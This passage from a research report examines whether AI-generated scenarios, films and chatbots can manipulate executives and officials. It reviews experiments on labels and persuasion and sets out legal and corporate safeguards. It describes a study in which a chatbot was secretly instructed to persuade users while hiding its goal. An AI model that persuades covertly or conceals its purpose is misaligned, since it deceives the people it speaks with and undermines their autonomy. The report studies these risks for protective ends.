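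The influence that remained may have a more innocent explanation. John Carter exists only in the experiment, so viewers may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Most people would call a film character a murderer even though they know an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although nothing in their participants' written explanations pointed to it. Directors asked how long a blockade would last might similarly give the answer that is true in the film, without noticing that they had done so.

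A larger study had the same problem, because its case was also fictional. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British people each, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than did people who had only read about the crash. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. This and the warning together cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with an unwarned group who heard that the witness was a respected doctor.

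Spearing and colleagues suggest that people hold on to a false accusation when nothing else explains what happened, as when they learn that the politician wasn't driving but not who was. A director who hears that the blockade is invented may be in a similar position, because the label doesn't give her another picture of next year. A second film in which the ships keep arriving would, so showing rival futures may help in a way that labels can't, though these experiments didn't test that.

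The comparison with deepfakes is limited. A fake confession is no evidence of guilt, so an ideal warning would eliminate its influence. But directors can still learn something true from a film about an invented blockade, such as that customers who leave in the spring may not return. If a label made them ignore the whole film, they would miss this lesson.

Some readers can still use a story as an illustration after learning that AI wrote it. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people read AI-written stories that quoted real responses from a community. Some found the stories less credible when they learned that AI had written them, but one decided to treat them as "examples instead of real parent experiences", which seems right.

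### Telling people what the sponsor wants

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the closest test of a sponsor label. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that supposedly represented a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and not to reveal that goal.

One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI. A third saw the same notice with the added statement "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, and its quoted instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

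| What people saw | Average shift towards the campaign's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label failed partly because nearly everyone, with or without the label, knew they were talking to a machine. People who were told the purpose learned something new. They raised more objections and found the conversation more manipulative, but were not noticeably angrier.

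This is the best experimental support for the concealment view, because the chatbot was the same for everyone and only what people knew about it changed. But the label also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose. People may have reacted more to that secrecy than to the purpose itself, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test the two separately. A head of procurement who openly says she favours local suppliers has no such secret, so her disclosure might have a smaller effect. Her directors may also find it harder to distrust a colleague than an anonymous campaign.

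People who learned the chatbot's purpose also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A sponsor that discloses its purpose therefore loses influence and goodwill that a dishonest sponsor keeps unless somebody finds out.

Telling people that a message is tailored to them seems to help much less. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) matched the text of British political advertisements to people's personalities. In three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 people, participants rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive than unmatched ones. A pop-up warning that an advertisement seemed tailored to them made no meaningful difference, though the studies were large enough to detect even a 5% reduction. The studies measured ratings rather than changes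 of opinion, so they aren't directly comparable with the chatbot results. Still, a finance director who learns that the worst scene was deliberately set in her home town may find it just as upsetting.

Half of the chatbot's influence also remained after full disclosure. Susser and colleagues could reply that this half is not manipulation, since people knew what the chatbot was doing and still found some of its arguments convincing. That is a fair defence of their definition, but people who depend on a board's decision need the directors to be right as well as informed.

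### Discounting by the right amount

Some labels make people trust sound material less and weak material more, whereas a good label would reduce trust only in weak material. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct science posts seem less credible. According to a press release about the study, *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), the label also made false posts seem more credible. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning also made people less willing to believe a genuine video. In the chatbot experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how much opinions changed but not whether they became more accurate, so people may have discounted good and bad arguments alike.

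An experiment is still needed to test whether a sponsor label leads viewers to discount the material by the right amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes forty accounts of a blockade, and the blockade lasts five months on average, with a standard deviation of two months. The longest of the forty will typically be about 2.16 standard deviations above the average, or a little over nine months. If a sponsor films that account without comment, directors may take nine months to be typical. If she says that she wants them to invest and that she picked the longest of forty, they should lower their estimate towards five months.

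Researchers could show managers either this film or one based on a typical five-month account, and randomly give them no label, a fiction label, an AI label or a sponsor label that truthfully explains why that account was chosen. The managers would then estimate how long a real blockade would last and decide how many months of parts to store. If the sponsor label lowered estimates from nine months to five after the first film and left them at five after the second, it would have helped managers reason. If it lowered both estimates by four months, it would only have made them suspicious, and those who saw the second film would store enough parts for one month instead of five.

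## Are executives and officials moved by vivid futures?

Most participants in the experiments on stories, AI persuasion and labels were students or members of the public. A sceptic would say that decision makers are harder to sway. Chief executives hear pitches every week, mostly from people who want money, and have learned to look past the presentation. Ministers have staff who check the figures. Both know they may have to defend their decisions to people who never saw the film.

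Much vivid material probably never reaches policymakers. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (2024) cites a study in which they said they read in detail only 27% of what they received and never got to 35% of it. In *Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use*, Morshed, Dodson and colleagues (2017) surveyed 265 American state legislators and 77 advocates working on cancer. The legislators used legislative research bureaus, the offices that do research for lawmakers, more than the advocates did. In *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control*, Schmidt, Ranney and Goldstein (2014) interviewed six former North Carolina legislators and three health lobbyists, and found that economic concerns came first in policy decisions.

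But these are officials' own accounts of how they work, and few politicians would tell a researcher that a good film had persuaded them. Experience also teaches people to spot bad pitches only if they later find out which ones were bad. A manager who buys an overpriced forklift finds out within months, but an executive who approves a strategy for 2040 may retire before anyone knows whether it was wise. Twenty years of hearing such pitches could make her more confident without making her a better judge of them.

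### Stories and figures for lawmakers

In 2009, public-health researchers sent briefs on breast-cancer screening to policymakers in six American states. They chose the states at random after grouping all 50 by population and by the party that dominated the legislature. About 35% of those approached replied, giving 291 responses from legislators, legislative staff and executive-branch administrators.

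Each person received one of four briefs at random. Two focused on a story and two on data. Within each pair, one used statewide figures and the other used local figures. Everyone then rated how clear and credible the brief was and how likely they were to use it or pass it on.

Legislators, legislative staff and administrators all found the briefs clear and credible, with average ratings between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5, but they differed over which one they would use. Legislators preferred the data-focused brief with state figures, while legislative staff preferred the story-focused brief with state figures. The researchers reported no clear preference among administrators.

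This is a problem for the sceptic, who relies on staff to filter out theatrics. If a brief has to get past an aide before it reaches the legislator, a good story may help it through. Staff may also have had a practical reason for their choice, since aides who draft speeches need stories to put in them. The contrast still needs to be replicated, because dividing 291 people among three kinds of job and four briefs leaves an average of only about 24 for each combination.

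The 2024 paper reports a similar trial with elected local officials, such as mayors, councillors and county commissioners. Early in 2022 the researchers invited 7,950 of them to read a brief online, and 331 (about 4%) finished the survey. Nearly half of those who finished were 67 or older.

Every brief argued that local governments should use zoning rules to reduce obesity. The standard version gave the facts in plain language. The second presented the risks through simple comparisons and graphics. The third told stories about two people in similar situations, one living in an area zoned only for family houses and the other in an area that also allowed other uses, and described how the zoning affected their daily lives. The fourth combined the stories with the risk comparisons.

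| Officials who agreed that the brief | Standard | Risk comparisons | Stories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| affected them emotionally | 26% | 28% | 39% | 36% |
| gave a strong reason to act | 59% | 52% | 32% | 42% |
| contained information they were likely to use | 43% | 47% | 37% | 40% |

Only the differences in the middle row were larger than chance would easily explain. The researchers nevertheless write that the stories affected officials more, and suggest using them to raise awareness early in a campaign. The trial provides little support for this advice, though it may still be good.

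The trial was also too small to show that format makes no difference to use. About 80 officials read each brief, so the stories could have lowered likely use by as much as 21 percentage points compared with the standard version, or raised it by as much as 9.

The result on reasons is the sceptic's best evidence. It suggests that officials can read a story, perhaps feel something, and still notice that it gives them few reasons to act on. If manipulation begins when reasoning is impaired, this is how they should respond. But the researchers asked them to judge the brief as an argument, and a story about two households doesn't much resemble one. They also didn't measure whether support for the zoning rules had changed. In the AI experiments, people sometimes thought less of an adviser and followed its advice anyway, so the stories could still have influenced officials who had a low opinion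 of them.

Officials were clearer about what they wanted, or at least what they thought they should want. Some 92% said data on the effects in their own area were important in deciding what to work on, and 89% said the same of cost-effectiveness, but only 44% said so of personal interest. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* stresses that the odds of using the brief were about seven times as high among officials who valued local data. However, only about 25 officials did not value it, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to more than 50.

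A preference for local detail is sensible, because a national average may be a poor guide to one town. But a sponsor can exploit this preference with an AI-generated film set on the mayor's high street, which will look local even if every number in it comes from somewhere else.

### Politicians make familiar mistakes

Politicians share some of the errors that vivid material can exploit. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the sort of decision tasks that psychologists usually give to the public. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the question described the outcomes.

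They were also more inclined than other people to continue with a project because of what they had already spent on it, and to keep whichever policy the question presented as the existing one. These tendencies might protect a minister from a film that calls for a change of course, but they would make the same minister easy to persuade with a film arguing for finishing a half-built railway.

Another experiment tested 211 elected politicians from the larger Dutch municipalities for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake people made about Linda the bank teller. The politicians made it in two of three scenarios. In a separate scenario, the size of a problem had too little effect on their answers, a bias called scope neglect. Both weaknesses matter for AI-generated futures because a film usually adds detail to a danger and shows its effect on one family, whether the danger threatens a street or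 a country.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both ordinary citizens and political elites, including current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The experiments contained 162 treatments, such as different wordings of a question. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found that elites and citizens responded differently to only 19 of the treatments.

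Guntermann and Lenz (2022) found a problem with this evidence against the sceptic in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They first removed 23 treatments that were placebos, checks or not really political. Of the 139 that remained, only 28 had a detectable effect on citizens and 30 on elites. Citizens and elites will look alike whenever a treatment affects neither group.

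Elites and citizens responded differently to 19 of the 30 treatments that affected elites. This figure probably exaggerates the gap, because choosing experiments in which elites reacted strongly also picks up some where the apparent reaction was due to chance. Guntermann and Lenz think the number of treatments is too small to support strong conclusions. Still, the researchers detected effects on elites about as often as on citizens, even though many of the elite samples were small, which makes effects harder to detect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in high office are generally immune.

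People who make mistakes on a questionnaire won't necessarily make the same ones at work. A politician who answers a question poorly may give a better answer with a week to think and a civil servant to raise objections.

### Using one error to correct another

Studies of managers have mostly concerned scenario planning. One supposed benefit is less overconfidence. Managers who forecast next year's market share tend to give too narrow a range, so the actual figure falls outside it more often than they expect.

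In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a scholar of business strategy, suggested that scenarios help by exploiting the conjunction fallacy, because when people find an unlikely future too believable, they take a wider range of outcomes seriously. In his experiments, MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins and market share after using scenarios.

This defence of vivid futures is unusual because its premise is that they distort judgement in a useful way. A facilitator who works this way tries to offset one error by causing a smaller one. Most people wouldn't call that manipulation if the executives knew about it and their estimates became more accurate. But a wider range isn't always more accurate, and a facilitator who shows only disasters will presumably stretch the range in one direction.

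Later experiments produced conflicting results about the basic effect. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students who had read scenarios were more confident in their long-range forecasts than students who had read none. Schoemaker's study had no such comparison group. But Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning made 252 graduate management students less influenced by how a choice was worded, and that it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just worked through a long exercise may want to believe it helped.

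### Poker chips at the port

The best evidence on experienced people comes from three workshops at American transport agencies. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes the workshops, where the invited experts included chief executives of freight companies, transport executives at large firms and government planners. The agencies were considering real investments in roads, railways and ports, and told the experts that their views would inform the plans.

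A few days before each workshop, the experts recorded whether they thought the agency should make each investment over the next 30 years and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in every group. The experts read a brochure about their scenario, then watched a video about it at the workshop and discussed what the region would need in that future.

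Next, each expert used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments, and vetoed one to three that would be a waste of money in that future. They then answered the original questions again. After lunch, everyone watched all the videos, heard the other groups' conclusions and answered the questions a third time.

At the second workshop, held at a seaport, the experts made 404 judgements before working with their own scenario, then made them again afterwards and changed 288. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable to it, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% across all investments.

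The experts were assigned to their scenarios by chance, so an expert who came to favour a rail line after a morning in one scenario might have turned against it in another. Nobody had told either group that its scenario was the most likely, yet the scenario influenced what the experts recommended for the real port. A sponsor who chooses the only scenario experts consider could therefore influence their recommendations.

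The influence was fairly small. If the changed judgements about useful and wasteful investments had followed the average pattern, about 66 would have moved in the direction the scenario suggested. Instead, 87 did, a difference of 21, or about one in twenty of all the judgements. Many of the other changes may have had nothing to do with the scenarios. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and the study had no group that answered twice without a workshop in between.

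The result is also partly circular. The researchers classified an investment as useful based on the chips the group had placed on it, and the same experts placed the chips and then gave the recommendations. An expert who liked the rail line for an unrelated reason would have bet on it and then recommended it. A panel that judged the investments without taking part in the workshop would have avoided this problem. The researchers also counted each expert's many answers separately, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

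Experts who initially said they were completely certain of a judgement changed it only 37% of the time, compared with 71% for judgements in general. This partly supports the sceptic. But an expert who is already certain that an investment is good cannot become more favourable to it, so the scale ruled out some changes. In any case, certainty makes people resist sound warnings as well as theatrics.

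Phadnis and colleagues cannot show how much the videos contributed, because everyone also read a brochure and talked for hours. They could have found out by giving half the groups the brochure and the discussion without the videos.

Seeing all the scenarios did not make the experts less confident. At the seaport, their average confidence was 81% both before and after the workshop, even though they changed 70% of the judgements measured at both points. Confidence also did not change overall at the first workshop, which was held at a state transport department.

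In the third workshop, at a federal agency, experts did change the kind of plan they preferred. Their options ranged from committing money to specific projects to setting it aside for later use. The share of recommendations for specific projects, the least flexible choice, fell from 65% to 50%, while one of the more flexible choices rose from 12% to 23%. Scenario planners hope for this change, since a flexible plan can work in several futures. But the questionnaire described how flexible each choice was, and after a day discussing uncertainty, the experts could easily have guessed which answer the organisers would like.

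### Believing the future that fits last week

The seaport experts who saw only one scenario tended to move towards it. An experiment with 68 business students in Turkey suggests that showing people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario together may not solve the problem.

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked students to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets and decide how many of each to make. Every student saw a chart of sales over the past 20 weeks. Some also received two short scenarios for each product, one hopeful and one gloomy. The researchers had generated the sales figures by adding random variation to a steady average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

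Students without scenarios missed this figure by about 17 units on average, those with mild scenarios by 24, and those with dramatic ones by 23. Standard forecasting software, which had only the charts, missed it by 11. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions and were no less overconfident than the others. Almost everyone underestimated how much demand could vary.

The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales. If sales had just risen above average, they took the hopeful story seriously and discounted the gloomy one. After a bad week they did the reverse. People who forecast from charts already read too much into the latest figure, and the scenarios gave them a reason to do it even more.

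One story therefore had more effect than the other, even though the pair was balanced. A board that watches two equally polished futures a month after a port strike may come away believing only the bleak one. The sponsor could bring this about by choosing the date of the meeting, without hiding or exaggerating anything.

Nothing in the stories could have improved a forecast, though, because demand varied at random around a fixed average. Any student who paid attention to them was likely to do worse, whereas real scenarios sometimes contain useful information. The dramatic stories did no more damage than the mild ones, so a safeguard aimed only at frightening material would have missed the harm done by the mild stories.

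*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation in which players could succeed only by abandoning a strategy that had stopped working. Players who used scenarios to imagine different futures were better at switching, apparently because they came to believe in a new strategy. The benefit depended on how well they had been doing before.

Scenarios did badly in Goodwin and colleagues' task, which rewarded people for ignoring them, and well in the simulation, which rewarded people for changing course. A simple explanation is that scenarios make people more willing to change their minds, which helps only when there is a good reason to.

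### Managers who generate their own futures

Executives can use AI to make futures themselves, as well as receiving them from consultants. In *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight* (2026), Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni tested how this affects the quality of ideas. They gave 252 professionals who made decisions about new products at work up to 90 minutes to suggest ways of developing a vacuum cleaner sold by a start-up.

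A quarter of the participants started coming up with ideas immediately. The others first imagined how the company's next ten years might go. One group did this without AI, another had to exchange between 5 and 15 messages with ChatGPT about the company's future, and the last had to exchange at least 16. Three experts then scored everyone's ideas for business potential, originality and feasibility, on a scale from 3 to 9.

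| Preparation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.10 |
| Imagining the future without AI | 6.25 |
| Imagining it with 5 to 15 ChatGPT exchanges | 7.20 |
| Imagining it with 16 or more exchanges | 5.35 |

Thinking about the future improved people's ideas, and some help from ChatGPT improved them further. But the people who used ChatGPT most did little better than those who hadn't thought about the future at all.

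Cristofaro and colleagues explain this by mental effort, which they measured by time spent on the task. Moderate users spent the most time, 61 minutes. But heavy users spent 45 minutes and still had worse ideas than people without AI, who spent only 34, so time can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the heavy users, who were told to send at least 16 messages about the future of a vacuum-cleaner company, ran out of good questions.

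The exact limits don't deserve much weight either. The researchers set them where the pattern of results changed in a small pilot study. The experiment took place in September 2023, and a manager using a current model could get much more from a single exchange. The experiment also measured the quality of product ideas, so it doesn't show whether heavy users became easier to persuade. But it suggests that professionals can rely too much on a model to imagine for them, which would leave them with fewer ideas of their own to compare with a finished scenario.

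Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, studied how innovation managers used ChatGPT to write scenarios. Some handed over the whole task. Others went back and forth with ChatGPT, using it for information while they developed their own thinking. Still others had it expand on what they already believed.

That third approach has no hidden sponsor and perhaps no manipulator at all. The manager chooses the idea, the model makes it longer and more fluent, and the manager may then feel that an outside source has confirmed it. People are not usually on guard against their own opinions, which sceptics overlook when they picture an experienced executive resisting somebody else's pitch. The problem becomes more serious when the manager shows the result to a board, because the directors will see a complete, confidently written scenario and may not realise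 that it began as one person's hunch.

The remedy probably lies in asking the model for objections as well, as Fazer's planners did.

### A memo from June 2028

Few vivid futures have reached as many powerful people as quickly as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini Research, an investment research firm founded by James van Geelen, wrote it with Alap Shah and published it on Substack, a newsletter platform, over a weekend in February 2026. It is written as an economic memo from June 2028 that describes imagined disasters as past events. In this report's terms, it is a simulated artifact, and it was cheap to produce because it needed no actors, headsets or bottled air.

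The memo described a 38% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and an unemployment rate of 10.2%, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the memo's scenario, AI agents had replaced white-collar workers, and companies had spent the savings on more AI, which led to more layoffs. People who had earned good salaries could no longer pay their mortgages, and software companies were defaulting on their loans.

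The memo also described real businesses in specific terms, including how new competitors, built cheaply with AI, had lured drivers away from the delivery company DoorDash by passing on nearly all of the delivery fee to them. A reader with no view on the future of the labour market could still easily picture a driver checking thirty apps at once.

On Monday 23 February, the first trading day after publication, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 800 points. Lichtenberg writes that the memo spooked markets. But the economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, says only that it "may have played a role" and that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day.

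Investors had other things to worry about. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, and he had responded with new ones. The European Union had suspended work on approving its trade deal with the United States, and there was talk of an American attack on Iran. Krugman thinks this unease helps explain why an essay with no new facts could have such an effect.

Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, which also reached an anxious public. Some of Welles's listeners mistook the broadcast for news, but everyone selling shares that Monday knew that the memo's events were invented. If the memo did move the market, that would fit the experiments in which telling readers that a story was fiction made little difference to its influence.

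Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Its author, Frank Flight, pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that daily use of AI at work was steady. He argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, that replacing so many workers would require far more computing power, and that the rising price of that power would make people cheaper for some tasks. He also argued that companies and shareholders would invest or spend the profits from AI, so the money would not vanish.

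Krugman likewise thinks the memo was wrong about the wider economy, because if AI makes things cheaper, most people will have more to spend elsewhere. He says this might not hold if the losers were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he sees no evidence of this. Other commentators were less dismissive. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to early industrial Britain, where output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated.

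The memo set out a chain of causes, so these critics could question each link. A film of empty offices would have given them much less to question. Their objections varied in strength. Job advertisements from early 2026 count against the memo's claim that software jobs were already collapsing, but they can't refute a prediction about 2028. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with its own business interests, so its rebuttal deserves the same scrutiny as the memo.

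Even if the memo caused some of the selling, it may not have convinced the sellers. A fund manager who thought it was nonsense might still have sold, expecting others to panic and push prices down. A board deciding whether to build a factory has much less reason to act on a story it doesn't believe.

Researchers could better judge whether the memo caused the fall by comparing the companies it named with similar companies it left out. If DoorDash fell much further than other delivery firms equally exposed to AI, the memo would be a likely cause. If they all fell together, tariffs or a general fear of AI would explain the drop just as well. The comparison still couldn't separate investors who believed the memo from those who were betting that others would sell.

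People also remember the memo because shares fell straight after it appeared. Analysts publish many alarming scenarios that don't lead anyone to sell shares, and these don't become famous. People likewise talk about the Australian manufacturer's blockade story and Superflux's polluted air because a decision followed each one. To learn how often vivid futures move decision makers, someone would have to start with a list of all the futures they were shown, including the ones they forgot.

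## Safeguards in law, in AI models and in the meeting

Nobody keeps a list of the futures that sponsors show to decision makers, and a board misled by a film may never find out. Safeguards therefore have to work before anyone complains. The European Union has tried to do this with its AI Act of 2024. Article 5 bans some manipulative uses of AI, and Article 50 requires labels on some AI-made material. Separate commitments apply to the companies that build the most advanced models. But the board can do the most, because it decides how to run the meeting.

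### A ban with four conditions

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans manipulative or deceptive AI that leads people into seriously harmful decisions. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Suppose the manufacturer's board meets in Rotterdam to watch the blockade film and then decides whether to buy the $20 million reserve of parts.

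The first condition is that someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system, and the head of procurement used one to make the film. One objection is that the ban covers a system that "deploys" a manipulative technique, while the directors watch only a video file. This objection would probably fail, because the European Commission mentions deceptive AI-generated content, alongside chatbots, as something the ban may cover. It would certainly fail if the directors questioned a simulated shift manager.

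Next, the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Images that flash past too quickly to notice are subliminal. The Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include background sound or imagery that makes people more anxious, and messages tailored to someone's personal vulnerabilities. The second would cover setting the worst scene in the finance director's home town. Invented shipping figures presented as real would be deceptive. A technique can count even if people know about it but can't resist it, so disclosure alone doesn't make a film lawful.

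The Commission contrasts this with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as long as it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people judge for themselves. A head of procurement who declares her interest and uses the planners' real figures is probably persuading lawfully, even if the music is sad.

The third condition is that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission considers a decision informed only if people know the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour. Few sponsors would think to tell a board that a vivid film can make a blockade seem more likely than it is. An authority doesn't have to prove that the sponsor meant to distort the decision. It also doesn't have to prove that the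 distortion has already happened, as long as it is likely. A sincere, frightened sponsor could therefore break the law, even though she would not be manipulating the board under Noggle's 1996 account.

Finally, the decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on someone other than the decision maker, such as a worker or a customer. But on the planners' figures the reserve is worth about $10 million, so the company would overpay by about $10 million, which a large manufacturer could absorb without anyone losing a job. If the purchase forced it to close a plant, the harm would be significant, but an authority would still have to trace a plausible link from the film to the vote and from the vote to the closure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition and describes the overall threshold as high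 and partly subjective.

So the openly sponsored film probably fails the second condition and is legal. A film with invented figures and a secret payment from a local supplier would meet the second condition and perhaps the third, but could easily fail the fourth. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so large, so Article 5 will probably apply to a board film only in an extreme case.

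The Commission sensibly allows companies to send their staff fake phishing emails as security training, because the deception is brief, teaches them something and does no serious harm. By the same reasoning, a workshop could open with a mock news bulletin.

### When a blockade film needs a label

Article 50 requires much less of a sponsor and is more likely to apply. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies whose AI systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. Viewers can't see these marks, so anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also tell people it was made with AI, no later than when they first see or hear it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

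The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the word covers empty docks in an invented blockade of 2031, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

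Whether the film would falsely appear authentic depends on what its audience expects. Directors who have come to watch a scenario know that the docks aren't really empty, so most of the film may not be a deepfake. But a shot that looks like archive footage of the last port closure could still be one, and so could a realistic synthetic version of the chief executive, which closely resembles one of the Commission's examples. The sponsor must consider every audience it can reasonably foresee, including staff at the company's other offices if it plans to send them the film. It doesn't have to anticipate a director forwarding the film to a friend.

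The maker of a deepfake in an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work still has to disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Design fiction may not qualify for this exception, because the European Commission interprets it strictly and excludes material whose nature might be unclear to its audience. A work that is both creative and informative needs the ordinary label. A film meant to help a board choose a strategy is hard to describe as anything other than informative, so its sponsor shouldn't count on the exception.

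Most written material needs no label. The rule on text covers only what someone publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest, so a mock memo for eight directors falls outside it. Even a published memo like Citrini's, had AI written it, would be exempt if a knowledgeable person had reviewed its substance and someone had taken editorial responsibility.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, helps companies comply. It includes an optional EU icon in three variants and guidance on where to put labels. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must do so another way and may face more questions from regulators.

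These labels show only that AI made the material. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose and instructions reduced its influence much more, but Article 50 doesn't require that. The duty to disclose normally falls on the company whose staff use the AI system, not on the individual employee. If the head of procurement misleads her board with an unlabelled deepfake she made as part of her job, the company may have to pay the fine.

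### What lobbying registers leave out

Lobbying law deals with who is behind a message, at least when the decision maker is a public official. In the United States, registered lobbyists report their clients, their income or spending, the issues they worked on and which parts of government they contacted. The EU's Transparency Register covers preparing information material and research as well as meeting officials, so a film for members of the European Parliament would count as lobbying. Britain's statutory register is much narrower. It covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on a client's behalf, but not a company's own staff.

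These registers help a journalist work out months later who was lobbying whom, but they don't help a minister during a screening, because they generally don't require the film to name its sponsor or the sponsor to file a copy.

An older American law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, comes closer. It requires people working for foreign governments and certain other foreign interests to state that fact conspicuously on the material they distribute, and to file copies with the Justice Department within 48 hours. A similar rule for AI-generated futures would let officials see who was behind one while they were watching it, and let outsiders examine it afterwards. It would need an exemption for harmless material, such as ministries' training videos.

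Even that rule would not cover futures that governments commission for themselves, such as the bottled air in the Emirates, or that companies make for their own boards. A head of procurement who shows her board a film isn't a lobbyist. Australian directors generally have to tell one another about a material personal interest in a decision, but a manager who presents to them may not be a director. A secret payment from a supplier would probably be an illegal bribe, but she would not have to disclose an ordinary wish to enlarge her department.

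### What the companies behind the models have promised

The companies that build AI models could in principle refuse to help. The European Commission has a voluntary code for them, separate from the one on labels. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters expected it to concern only 5 to 15 companies. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must examine, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

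A signatory must first set measurable levels of risk for such harm and decide which are acceptable, with a margin for error. It then writes scenarios of how its model could cause the harm, tests the model, for example in experiments with people, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk exceeds the acceptable level, the company can't release the model until it has reduced the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who can use it. The company reports all this to the EU's AI Office before release. Afterwards it monitors for misuse and gives independent evaluators access to the model.

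The code could protect a finance minister better than a manufacturer's board. It covers only risks that are large enough to affect the European market and capable of spreading widely, which excludes one company's mistaken purchase of spare parts. But if a model could reliably persuade central bankers to make bad decisions, its maker would have to act.

The code also applies to model makers but not to sponsors, and a sponsor can use an open model that anyone can download to write a frightening story.

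Developers also have their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI promised not to let people use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency as well as honesty and transparency, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

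*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes helping people with facts and evidence from exploiting their emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. Many films about the future fit neither description. The film that revealed $100 million of overlooked losses did so through a shift manager's story that was both emotional and true to the facts. Google has added harmful manipulation, on an exploratory basis, to the dangerous capabilities it tracks. But the measure covers direct conversations between people and AI, not a model that helps one person make a film for another. King writes that the company will study audio, video and images next.

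The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 draws a more useful line. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses. This is close to the philosophers' idea of an emotion that fits its object. However, the rule covers only Claude's own attempts to influence people. Claude's honesty rules don't forbid writing a persuasive essay for a user, so whether Claude should write one depends on whether it is likely to do harm.

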